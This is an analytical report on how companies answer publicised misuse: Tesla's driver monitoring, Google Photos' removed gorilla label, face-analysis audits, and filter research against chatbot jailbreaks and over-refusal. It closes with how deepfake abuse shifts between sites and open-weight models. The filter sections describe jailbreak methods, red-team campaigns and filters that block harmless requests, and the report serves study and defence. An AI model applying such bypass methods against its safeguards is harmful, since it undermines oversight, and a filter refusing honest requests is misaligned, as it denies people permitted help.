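By 2025 Tesla was moving towards requiring less supervision from drivers. Its main product was now Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that also requires constant attention despite its name. In an email to the company that year, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, listed two public statements from August. One said that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention", and the other promised fewer of the alerts that owners call nags.

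Topka also worried about a new function that displayed the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" when the driver showed signs of drowsiness. She pointed out that this encouraged people to use the system when they might be unable to supervise it. Futurism, citing WIRED, reported a related warning from Charlie Klauer, a researcher at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, that giving tired people even less to do could backfire.

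Tesla's position has some merit, because a car whose software makes fewer mistakes can perhaps give fewer alerts without becoming more dangerous. But people supervise a better system less carefully. An owner who admitted to sleeping while FSD drove told NBC News, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

In August 2026, *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) described a genre of posts in which drivers slept, played video games, watched television or worked on laptops. One driver boasted that he had beaten the eye-tracking camera. Many of these owners were showing off a benefit of the car, whereas the people who publicised Tay's tweets or Grok's pictures were often appalled by them.

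NBC News then found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Popa describes the drivers as "asleep or otherwise distracted", a broader category. The count doesn't show how common this is, because most people who doze off don't film themselves and a few who film themselves may be pretending. It can also be hard to tell from a clip which system the car was using. Carscoops could not establish whether a Model X in one such video was running FSD or the simpler Autopilot.

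Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited the count in a letter to the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, on 9 September. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that he demanded NHTSA make sure carmakers have adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. According to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Representative Krishnamoorthi's office, 2026), he asked whether NHTSA had discussed the videos with Tesla, whether it had tested the camera with the driver's eyes or the lens covered, and what findings would lead to a recall. He wanted an answer by 30 September.

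The letter refers to an NHTSA investigation of about 3.2 million cars with FSD, which Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* describes as one step from a recall. NHTSA (2026) is examining crashes in which something impaired the view of the car's outward-facing cameras and the system gave little or no warning. A recall on those grounds might not change how the cars monitor drivers.

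Tesla is not publicly known to have tightened its driver monitoring afterwards. In November, police in Ottawa charged another Tesla driver with sleeping at the wheel, and Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, still described the safeguards as easy to bypass. Tesla may have made a change without announcing it, but by early December more than 14 weeks had passed since Lambert's article, longer than the 2016 speed cap took. On the available evidence, publicity has not led to a restriction.

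The most likely reason Tesla has not tightened its monitoring is that its marketing now has the same message as the videos. In 2015 Musk could call hands-free stunts crazy without disparaging the product, but in 2025 Tesla was advertising a reduced need for attention as progress. Stricter monitoring would annoy the customers who like FSD most. Drivers are also easy to blame, since they remain legally responsible, and police in California had issued 13 citations by September. Lawsuits put more money at stake than videos do, and Electrek (2026) mentions claims of up to $14.5 billion over Tesla's driver assistance and a verdict of $243 million over one fatal crash. Another video of a sleeping driver is unlikely to make Tesla tighten its monitoring if sums like these have not.

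### The devices Tesla did shut down

Tesla can act quickly against misuse when it wants to. In April 2026, owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey reported that the company had remotely switched off FSD in their cars. The owners had installed unauthorised devices, costing about €500, that enabled FSD where regulators had not approved it for their cars. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reports that Tesla permanently banned some owners in China, including people who had paid for the software. Tesla also warned owners by email that it might refuse warranty repairs.

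A developer's public demonstration had helped make such devices popular, so this restriction may also have been reactive, though Electrek doesn't say that the demonstration prompted it. An owner with a forbidden device could lose FSD permanently, a far harsher penalty than the week-long loss of Autopilot that a driver could face under the 2023 recall for repeatedly ignoring the road.

Electrek accuses Tesla of a double standard. Omar Qazi, a prominent promoter of FSD, published videos of long drives in which he never touched the wheel and no alerts appeared. Electrek concludes that he was using a device to suppress them. Musk often shared the videos. He may not have known of any device, but Tesla was well placed to notice the missing alerts. NHTSA had also written to Tesla about a hidden setting that reduced or removed the alerts, warning that the setting could make drivers less attentive.

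Part of the difference may be technical. Tesla can check the logs to see whether an unauthorised device was connected to the car, but it has to judge whether a driver was paying attention. If it makes the monitoring stricter, it will sometimes penalise drivers who were watching the road.

Tesla also had more to lose abroad. In South Korea, using such a device can lead to two years in prison. In Europe, Tesla was days from winning Dutch approval for FSD, which it received that same month after 18 months of work and more than 400 requirements. Five other EU countries had accepted the Dutch certificate by September. Cars running unapproved software on European roads could have embarrassed Tesla in front of the officials whose consent it needed. American drivers who slept at the wheel posed no comparable threat, because FSD was already on sale in the United States and NHTSA would have had to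 build a case to restrict it.

### What crash records and recall powers add

NHTSA can investigate carmakers in ways that no regulator has investigated a chatbot company. A standing order requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. The agency can also demand videos and data logs, ask rival companies the same questions and test a fix on its own track. With these powers, it could establish that a hazard had been visible for ten seconds before a particular crash. By contrast, after Microsoft capped Bing's conversations, nobody outside the company could check how often they still went wrong. A bad conversation may cause harm weeks later, or in a way that nobody connects with the chatbot, and the reporting duties that now apply to some AI models do not change that.

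Good records can also show that a restriction is unnecessary. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), NHTSA investigated nearly 2.6 million Teslas over a function that lets owners move a parked car by phone, and it had reports of about 100 crashes. The crashes were mostly at low speed and injured nobody, though they might have looked alarming in a series of clips. NHTSA closed the case after Tesla updated the software.

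Users' videos can give regulators leads. NHTSA cited media reports among its reasons for opening *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), an investigation that covers about 2.9 million cars. Anyone can also petition for an investigation. In September 2026, somebody did so with three links to footage of Tesla's driverless taxis allegedly speeding in school zones. NHTSA opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), about two weeks later, but it still has to decide whether to grant the petition. A viral post about a car can start a procedure that ends in a recall, whereas one about a chatbot mostly has to rely on embarrassing the company.

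The procedure is slow, though, and works best once people have been hurt. Fatal crashes resemble the focusing events that change policy more closely than any video does. NHTSA heard about sleeping drivers at a Senate hearing in 2019, but Tesla filed its recall only in 2023, after the agency had linked 14 deaths to one type of crash.

Tesla's count of Autopilot crashes is too low, by an unknown amount. The company mostly receives crash data when an airbag or a similar device goes off, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report.

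Even accurate counts can be misleading without the right comparison. In 2017 NHTSA reported that the rate of airbag crashes in Teslas fell by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. That figure covered all miles driven, including those with Autopilot off, so it could not show whether using Autopilot was safer. The argument continues over FSD. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office, lawmakers said Tesla's methods "systematically inflate FSD's apparent safety advantage".

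The public can see less of Tesla's crash reports than the regulator can. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey that killed a school board member. Tesla had reported that driver assistance was engaged, but the public record is redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026) had the same problem in November, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The public files can show that driver assistance was on when somebody died, but often not which system it was or what the driver was doing.

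NHTSA can also re-examine a problem after a company has announced a fix. It did this in November 2026 with Waymo, which had recalled the software in its driverless taxis because they were passing stopped school buses. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update.

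## Whether a fix covers the problem or only the example shown

NHTSA kept counting incidents after Waymo's recall update, so it could tell that the recall had not solved the problem. The check on most AI products is cruder. People who saw the viral post try the same trick and, when it fails, conclude that the company has fixed the fault, although the trick would also fail if the company had blocked only that one request.

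Fixes fall into roughly three types, according to how much they block. An example fix blocks the published request or output and little else. A class fix blocks the kind of behaviour the example shows, including versions nobody has posted yet. A capability removal removes the whole function, including its harmless uses. Meta removed a capability when it withdrew account tagging from Muse Image. X's clothing rule for Grok, which blocked bikinis but not leotards, fell between an example fix and a class fix.

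How broad a fix looks also depends on how people describe the problem. The same viral picture can be an example of "pictures of strangers in bikinis", "pictures of strangers in revealing clothes" or "pictures of strangers altered without their consent", and each description covers more pictures than the last. A company can truthfully say it has fixed the whole problem if it describes the problem narrowly enough.

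### Testing with new examples

A developer can find out how broad a fix is by testing it on examples that were not used to make it. Before changing anything, the developer collects cases of the misuse and sets some aside, hidden from the engineers building the fix. It runs the old version on these cases to confirm that the misuse works, since a request that never succeeded cannot show an improvement. Then it runs the new version on the same cases. The developer also needs to test harmless requests that resemble the misuse. Without them, it cannot tell whether the fix blocks only that class of misuse or removes the capability altogether.

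| Test | Example fix | Class fix | Capability removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published request | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| New requests of the same kind, held out | Mostly succeed | Mostly fail | Fail |
| Harmless requests that resemble the misuse | Succeed | Mostly succeed | Fail |

The held-out cases have to differ enough from the cases used to build the fix. If they are only light rewordings, a narrow fix will look broad, so ideally some come from people who did not work on the fix. After a viral post, the company may have only one screenshot. If it builds the fix around that screenshot, it has nothing left to test with until it finds or writes more examples.

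A filter can also get credit for refusals the chatbot would have made without it. The paper *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) covers this problem, and its title refers to the share of credited refusals that actually came from the filter. Running the same requests with the filter switched off and comparing the results corrects for this.

### The missing gorillas

On Sunday 28 June 2015, a New York software developer named Jacky Alciné posted on Twitter that Google Photos had labelled him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied that this was "100% not OK", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. By Monday he had announced that Google would stop using the label. FOX61's *Google rushes to fix software that tagged African Americans as gorillas* (2015) reported that the company was still cleaning up its search results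 and working on longer-term improvements.

Google had simply blocked the word, along with words for chimpanzees, according to The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018). This stopgap lasted much longer than one would expect. In 2018, WIRED tested the app on 40,000 images containing animals, according to an article in the AI Incident Database (2018).

Five years later, reporters ran a smaller test for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), loading 44 pictures of people, animals and objects into several photo apps and searching them. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although all of them were in the collection. The only primates it recognised were lemurs, which look much less like people. Apple's app gave almost the same results,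 except that searching for gorillas returned a picture of Gorilla Tape, because the word was printed on it.

Google's spokesman confirmed that the gap was deliberate. The company had decided that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Removing the capability prevents a repeat of the particular insult that Alciné received, because an app that never uses the word cannot apply it to a person.

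Removing a label does not correct the underlying fault. Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the training images had included too few photographs of Black people, so the software had not been trained well enough on darker skin. Years later, Google's Nest security camera made the same kind of error in internal tests, mistaking some Black people for animals. Google's testing had evidently improved, since it fixed the camera before customers could use the feature, but the 2015 fix had not prevented the weakness from appearing in another product.

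It is unclear whether Google has since corrected the classifier in Photos. Google said it had diversified its image collections. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, the company's visual search tool, it did not name the animal but offered photographs of other gorillas as similar pictures, so it could presumably recognise one. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that both companies could now tell apes from people and were afraid for their reputations. But recognising a gorilla is the easier part of the task. Alciné complained that the software had labelled a person as a gorilla, and nobody outside Google can test for that error while the label is off.

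Even a good internal test would leave some doubt. If Google ran the classifier on a million photographs of dark-skinned people and found no such error, the true error rate could still be as high as about three in a million, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Over a billion such photographs, that would mean up to 3,000 insulting labels. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while", since few people need to search for gorillas and a single mistake can do great damage. Her argument is sound, and it also explains why the block became permanent. Keeping the block had little downside for Google, and restoring the label could only cause trouble.

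Nobody appears to have published a retest since 2023, and the product has changed. Android Authority's *Google Photos can finally remember how much you don't want to use* (2026) reports that users can now switch between the classic search and one that runs on Google's Gemini model. The newspaper's results may no longer apply to either version.

In another case, outsiders did catch a fix that was too narrow. In 2012 the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble published an article complaining that the first Google result for "Black girls" was a pornographic site. Such sites soon disappeared from the results for that search. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, later found signs that Google had not fixed the underlying problem in its algorithms. Reporters could keep testing search because Google had left it running.

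### Companies that critics named and companies they did not

Single cases cannot show whether public criticism tends to produce broad fixes. The strongest comparison concerns face analysis, software that estimates traits such as gender or age from a photograph. It is only a parallel to the cycle of viral posts, because the critics were researchers with a systematic test rather than users with screenshots.

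In February 2018 a study called Gender Shades publicly reported how often products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misjudged the gender of parliamentarians in a set of photographs. The products made the most errors on women with darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The gap in the table is each product's error rate for the group it served worst minus its error rate for the group it served best, in percentage points.

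| Company | Named in 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions within about seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and none of the products became less accurate overall. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, so the improvement went beyond fixing particular pictures the companies had seen.

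IBM's figures show why an outsider should do the testing. The company reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a replica it built of the photograph set, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17%.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody tested either company in 2017. Their systems may not have changed since then, or may have improved from even worse results. The original study also named large, influential suppliers rather than choosing companies at random, and such suppliers may have been quicker to improve anyway. Kairos had followed the controversy closely enough to respond to it publicly. With only five companies, one unusual firm can change the overall result.

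The design also cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of the private warning. The researchers sent their results to the three companies on 19 December 2017, more than seven weeks before press coverage began. IBM released its new version 66 days after that warning and two weeks after the first major article. Two weeks is a short time to retrain and release a product, so IBM had probably started earlier, perhaps because it knew publication was coming.

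Amazon's later results strengthen the case for publicity. *Actionable Auditing* named the company in January 2019. That October, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company no earlier audit had covered, on photographs of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). Amazon's gap in judging gender was now 0.5 points and Microsoft's was 0.25, while Clarifai's was 19.1. Celebrity photographs may be easier than parliamentary ones, but that does not explain why Clarifai's gap was so much larger on the same photographs.

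The fixes may not have extended to estimating age. In the same test, the gap on that task was 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon, and both products did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested. The numbers fit this explanation, but estimating age is a harder task for all three products, and nobody had measured the age gap before the audits. Clarifai's age gap was only 11.2 points, largely because it estimated age poorly for everyone. It is safer to conclude that the companies' fixes worked on new faces, with no sign that they carried over to new tasks.

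### Filters built from a few examples

These companies took months to retrain a face classifier, but a filter in front of a chatbot can change much faster. Several research groups have tested whether a filter made quickly can also cover more than the example shown.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with as few as one successful example of each of six known methods for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per method, applying the same approach to different harmful requests. The researchers used the examples and imitations, mixed with harmless requests, to build five kinds of defence.

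The most effective defence was a retrained classifier that checked requests before they reached the chatbot. With one example per method, it cut the success rate of new attempts by 99.6%, and by 93.6% when the methods were altered in ways the classifier had never seen. A word-pattern filter also did well against new attempts that used the original methods, but its performance dropped much more on the altered ones. The experiment thus measured the difference between an example fix and a class fix under controlled conditions. Without the imitations, the best defence still let through 12% of attempts, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

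Peng and colleagues found that the retrained classifier blocked hardly any more harmless requests than before. But the test was easy, because the harmless requests came from real ChatGPT conversations that others had already cleared of inappropriate material, so few would have resembled misuse. The researchers also devised the altered methods themselves, and they acknowledge that people who knew how the defence worked might find ways to exploit it.

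A filter that updates itself must first detect that a request is new. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for requests unlike anything in its training data and learns from them. Existing filters stopped as few as 12% of attacks of an unfamiliar type, while this one stopped 100% after a median of two updates. It is weaker against new harmful content in ordinary language, because that content doesn't look unusual.

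In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8 out of 100 on one new type of misinformation because its detector never went off. The score, called F1, penalises both missed misuse and wrongly flagged harmless requests. The paper's own system maintains a commercial filter sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs two of the researchers. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, then language models write about 4,000 training records, half harmful and half harmless. For a new harmful topic, the harmless records cover the same subject, such as advice on how to stop gambling alongside advice on how to gamble. The system keeps every record that the current filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence, but only some of the easy ones. It releases the retrained filter only if the filter scores at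 least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier one.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026 the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, and staff took over the other one after the system failed twice. The researchers tested the final version against six of the threats, using live traffic kept out of training, and it scored between 96 and 99 on each. It scored between 92 and 97 on three more test sets, which they rebuilt from attacks published by other researchers.

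Each of these updates also covered its target class but little beyond it. The first raised the filter's score on the target class from 73 to 97, but only from 22 to 25 on the misinformation that had defeated AdaptiveGuard. A second update, aimed at that misinformation, raised the latter score to 99.

Fixing a gap in the filter did not require blocking more harmless requests. On gambling, the original filter caught 43% of harmful requests and blocked 18% of harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 99% of harmful requests and blocked 1.5% of harmless ones. Against one method of disguising requests, the original filter caught 97% of harmful requests, but only because it blocked nearly everything that looked similar, including 67% of harmless requests. The retrained filter caught about as many harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of harmless ones.

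The results are impressive, but the measured time starts only when staff begin to confirm a threat, so it excludes any delay before they notice it. The company was also largely testing its own product on its own customers' traffic.

### Blocking a class in advance

A company can also define the whole class of problem before anyone posts an example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes filters trained on artificial conversations, which researchers generated from a written list of what is and isn't acceptable. The filters withstood varied attempts to bypass them that were absent from the training data, including some with entirely new strategies. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they increased refusals by about 19, or 0.38 percentage points.

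A later version evaluates each answer together with the question that produced it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A check that uses very little compute monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a check that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts on this system, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, and no method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions. At its earlier rate, the filter the researchers started from would have shown about four serious weaknesses in that many attempts, so the improvement is likely, but the numbers are very small.

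The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier rate of 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the drop.

A rate like 0.05% depends heavily on how narrow the forbidden subject is and on which harmless requests the filter sees. The general-purpose filters in *PGuard* (2026) wrongly blocked about 4% to 5% of harmless text requests from real traffic, and 6% to 15% on test sets built to provoke over-refusal. A filter examined in *0%, 45%, or 99%* blocked 76% to 81% of harmless requests chosen to be as difficult as possible. A company that reports a low rate on ordinary traffic has therefore not shown that its filter allows honest questions that sound like misuse, such as those a nurse or novelist might ask.

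### When a fast fix can also be a broad one

A company can fix a misuse both quickly and broadly if it can describe the misuse well enough to generate new examples, along with similar-looking harmless requests, and if each instance does limited damage. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm, because the company learns of the gap only after somebody has used it. For weapons, a company has to block the whole class of misuse in advance.

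Google's fault in 2015 was easy to describe, but one more mistake would have been very damaging, so removing the label within a day was reasonable. However, the removal also meant that users could no longer see or report the error, so the complaints that had exposed the fault stopped, whether or not the fault remained. Bing's conversation cap similarly deprived Microsoft of new examples from real use, because it ended conversations before the confusion could develop.

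A company can block a bad output from reaching users and still record it internally. Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter alongside a live product for a month and recorded what it would have refused. Google could likewise have kept computing the blocked label without displaying it, and had staff check every picture of a person that received it. Users' photographs are private, so this would have required volunteers or licensed pictures, and it would have taken longer than removing the label. But it would have produced an error rate, which Google could have published so that outsiders could judge whether the block was still necessary. The New York Times found that Google instead improved the technology behind the scenes and never let users judge the results.

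## Where misuse goes after a restriction

Even a fix that blocks a whole class of misuse applies only to one company's product, so someone refused by one image generator can try another. Criminologists call it displacement when blocked offenders move to another place, time, target or method. They have also observed the opposite, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls in places that a preventive measure did not cover.

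### What crime research found

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder to commit, for instance with better locks. They concluded that displacement, where blocking a crime in one place moves it to another, seems to be "the exception rather than the rule". The evaluations had looked for displacement or diffusion, where crime also falls beyond the intended target, more than 570 times. They found signs of displacement in 26% of those checks and signs of diffusion in 27%.

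The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for American police, groups the results by what the offenders changed. The last column of the table adds a rough equivalent for AI products.

| What changes | Displacement found | Diffusion found | Equivalent for an AI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 23% | 37% | Using another company's generator |
| Target | 33% | 24% | Altering pictures of different people |
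| Type of offence | 26% | 16% | Switching to another kind of harassment |
| Method | 22% | 12% | Rewording the request |
| Time | 36% | 16% | Waiting until the company relaxes the limit |

These percentages are only a rough guide. They count checks rather than crimes, and reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, according to the Center's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare, any crime that moved to another place tended to be less than the crime the measure prevented. A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of larger areas and also found displacement uncommon. But evaluators can miss it, because offenders may move somewhere that keeps no records or switch to a crime that people seldom report.

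According to the Center's guide, whether offenders move depends mainly on their motivation, their familiarity with the alternatives and the opportunities nearby. Career criminals will learn a new method if they have to, but if a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Diffusion happens partly because offenders don't know how far a new measure extends, so they overestimate the risk or effort elsewhere.

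Motivation probably works in much the same way online. Someone who asked Grok for a bikini picture because everyone else was doing it resembles the casual shoplifter. Opportunity is different, since another generator may be a few seconds away. Users can also find out whether a second chatbot has the same restriction by asking it, which leaves less of the uncertainty that produces diffusion. We should therefore expect more displacement between AI products than between streets, though we can't estimate how much more from the crime research.

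### Calculating how much moved

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, developed a measure called the weighted displacement quotient for studying burglary. It needs counts from three places: A, where the restriction applies; B, the likely substitute; and C, a control that the restriction should not affect. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after, the formula, which also appears in the Center's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, is:

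(B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Dividing by C, the control product's count, adjusts for changes that would have happened anyway. In an invented example, a company restricts its image generator, and abusive pictures from it fall from 1,000 a month to 400. Those from a rival product rise from 500 to 800, while those from a control product stay at 1,000. The top of the formula is 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3, and the bottom is 0.4 − 1.0, or −0.6. The quotient is −0.5, so the rival's increase offset half the reduction, and the restriction still prevented 300 pictures a month.

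The Center's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* explains that a quotient between 0 and −1 means some misuse moved, but less than the restriction removed. A quotient below −1 means the substitute gained more misuse than the restricted place lost. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. The sign is misleading unless misuse at A fell relative to the control.

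The quotient can't show whether a result is due to chance, and it becomes unstable when counts are small. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler and Ratcliffe, 2018) therefore uses differences instead of ratios and adds a separate control for B. If B's control stays at 500 in the example, the net change is −300. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is the square root of the sum of all eight counts, or about 75. The fall is four times that size, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If every count were 100 times smaller, the quotient would still be −0.5, but the net change would be only −3 with a standard error of about 7.5, and chance could easily produce a change that small.

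Their test assumes that incidents are independent, but incidents of AI misuse often aren't. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found that a single user had uploaded 975 of one sharing site's models for imitating real people. If that user switched sites, it could look as though many users had moved.

Choosing B, the place to look for displaced activity, is harder still. For burglary, the obvious candidate is the ring of streets around the protected area. *The geographical movement of a crime* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) found that diffusion was more likely than displacement there in the burglary schemes it studied. AI products have no such ring, and a researcher who watches the wrong substitute will find no displacement even if a lot occurred.

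### Three forums after a law and a site closure

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied a related disruption. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had already indicated he would sign. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later a large site for sexual deepfakes closed, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. The researchers treated the two events as one shock and counted weekly activity on three other forums over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. The forums were 4chan, an anonymous message board, and two whose names the researchers withheld.

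The study used a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the shock. For each deepfake category, it weighted other pornographic categories on the same forum so that their weighted average closely tracked the deepfake category before the shock. The estimated effect is the gap that opened afterwards. The study then repeated the calculation for each of the other categories, as if the shock had affected that category, to see how often a gap that large appeared by chance.

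| Forum and category | What they counted | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
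| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

Two of Website B's categories showed no significant change. Its users choose their own tags, so some may have changed their tags without changing what they posted. The 4chan result is large but statistically weak. The comparison covered only ten categories, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.1, and the researchers count the result as significant for that reason. All of 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April. The category is a good indicator of demand for sexual deepfakes, since 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for them.

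Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity between sites rather than suppressing it. The evidence against suppression is good, at least on these forums, but the evidence that activity moved is weaker, partly because the rise on Website A began in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British deadline of 16 March under the Online Safety Act. When the researchers moved the start of the shock to 16 March, the gap in posts was about the same, at 763 a week.

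The size of the increases is a bigger problem. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite an earlier count of 48,734 posts over the closed site's seven years, about 134 a week. The significant increases on the three forums add up to more than 4,100 a week. Taken at face value, these figures give a displacement quotient of about −30, but closing a site can't displace thirty times the activity it had. The posts aren't strictly comparable, and the closed site may have been busier near the end, but Website A alone gained more than five times the closed site's weekly average.

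Rapid improvements in AI video generators in 2025 probably also contributed to the growth. A synthetic control based on ordinary pornography would not capture their effect, so the method would attribute it to the law and the closure.

The shock was also very different from a restriction on an AI product. When a forum closes, people keep their tools and can share the results on another forum, but replacing a restricted generator may require money or skill. The study also did not test enforcement of the law, because platforms' duty to remove reported images within 48 hours took effect only in May 2026.

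### The tools that remain

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind such images into 11 kinds, from training data to payment processors. Three of these matter most to a user looking for an alternative after their usual generator starts refusing requests.

The closest substitute is another closed model, which runs on a company's servers, or another way to reach the same one, such as Grok's website after X's paywall. Switching takes almost no effort, but the company that runs the model can also refuse requests. Apps built to undress people in photos take almost no skill to use either, and some charge as little as six cents a picture. Ding and colleagues cite a January 2026 count of 55 apps capable of this in Google's store and 47 in Apple's.

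Open-weight models are the hardest to restrict. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, so anyone can download a copy, modify it and run it on their own computer. They cannot later impose a usage cap on that copy or withdraw it. Running a model this way takes more skill than using an app, as well as suitable hardware. A typical image model needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, while a video model needs 24, which many users don't have.

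These barriers have been falling. The face-swapping programs of the late 2010s required considerable skill and produced inconsistent results, while current tools can work from a single photograph in minutes. A restriction that would have stopped most people in 2018 may now only delay them briefly.

The map also shows which companies can act against several substitutes at once. Apple and Google removed dozens of undressing apps after the press reported the January count. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. Such measures make displacement harder because they affect both the restricted product and some of its rivals, but they don't affect models people have already downloaded.

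Open-weight models already produce many of the sexual fakes on 4chan. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected 24,105 of these fakes from the site's adult requests board over 41 days in early 2026. Detection software attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family of open-weight models, and two thirds of the videos to a single open-weight family. Restricting Grok or ChatGPT would not affect these images and videos. The attribution left out photographs in which only the clothing had changed, the kind of edit Grok's users had made popular, because the software identifies them poorly. The figures may therefore understate the role of simple apps and chatbots.

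Most people on the board cannot make the pictures themselves, so they post a photograph and wait for a skilled user, whom Cui and colleagues call a provider, to respond. The researchers matched responses to only 22.6% of 16,876 requests, though the true rate is probably higher because their face-matching software missed some. Just 61 providers who used consistent names posted a fifth of all the material, and the busiest posted 780 items.

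A casual user who loses access to a generator and tries this board will therefore usually get nothing. But one provider can serve many people with no skill, and 17 of the 61 also gave others practical advice on making such material, so the shortage of skill limits displacement only while there are few providers.

The study cannot show whether former Grok users joined the board, because it began on 27 January, 13 days after X announced its clothing rule, and has no earlier data for comparison.

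### Whether added effort is enough

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that safeguards are still useful when some unsafe models are available, because making misuse take more effort reduces harm even if it cannot prevent every case. Their main evidence comes from three generations of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. The company trained the first on web images that included pornography. It filtered adult content out of the data for the second, released in November 2022. Many users complained, and the company apparently stopped filtering for the third, SDXL.

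Kamachee and colleagues then searched Civitai, a large site where people share modified models and the pictures they make. Three search terms for sexual content returned at least 179,000 results for the first generation and 300,000 for SDXL, but only 128 for the second. Civitai also listed 37,075 modified models tagged as sexual for the first generation and 186 for the second.

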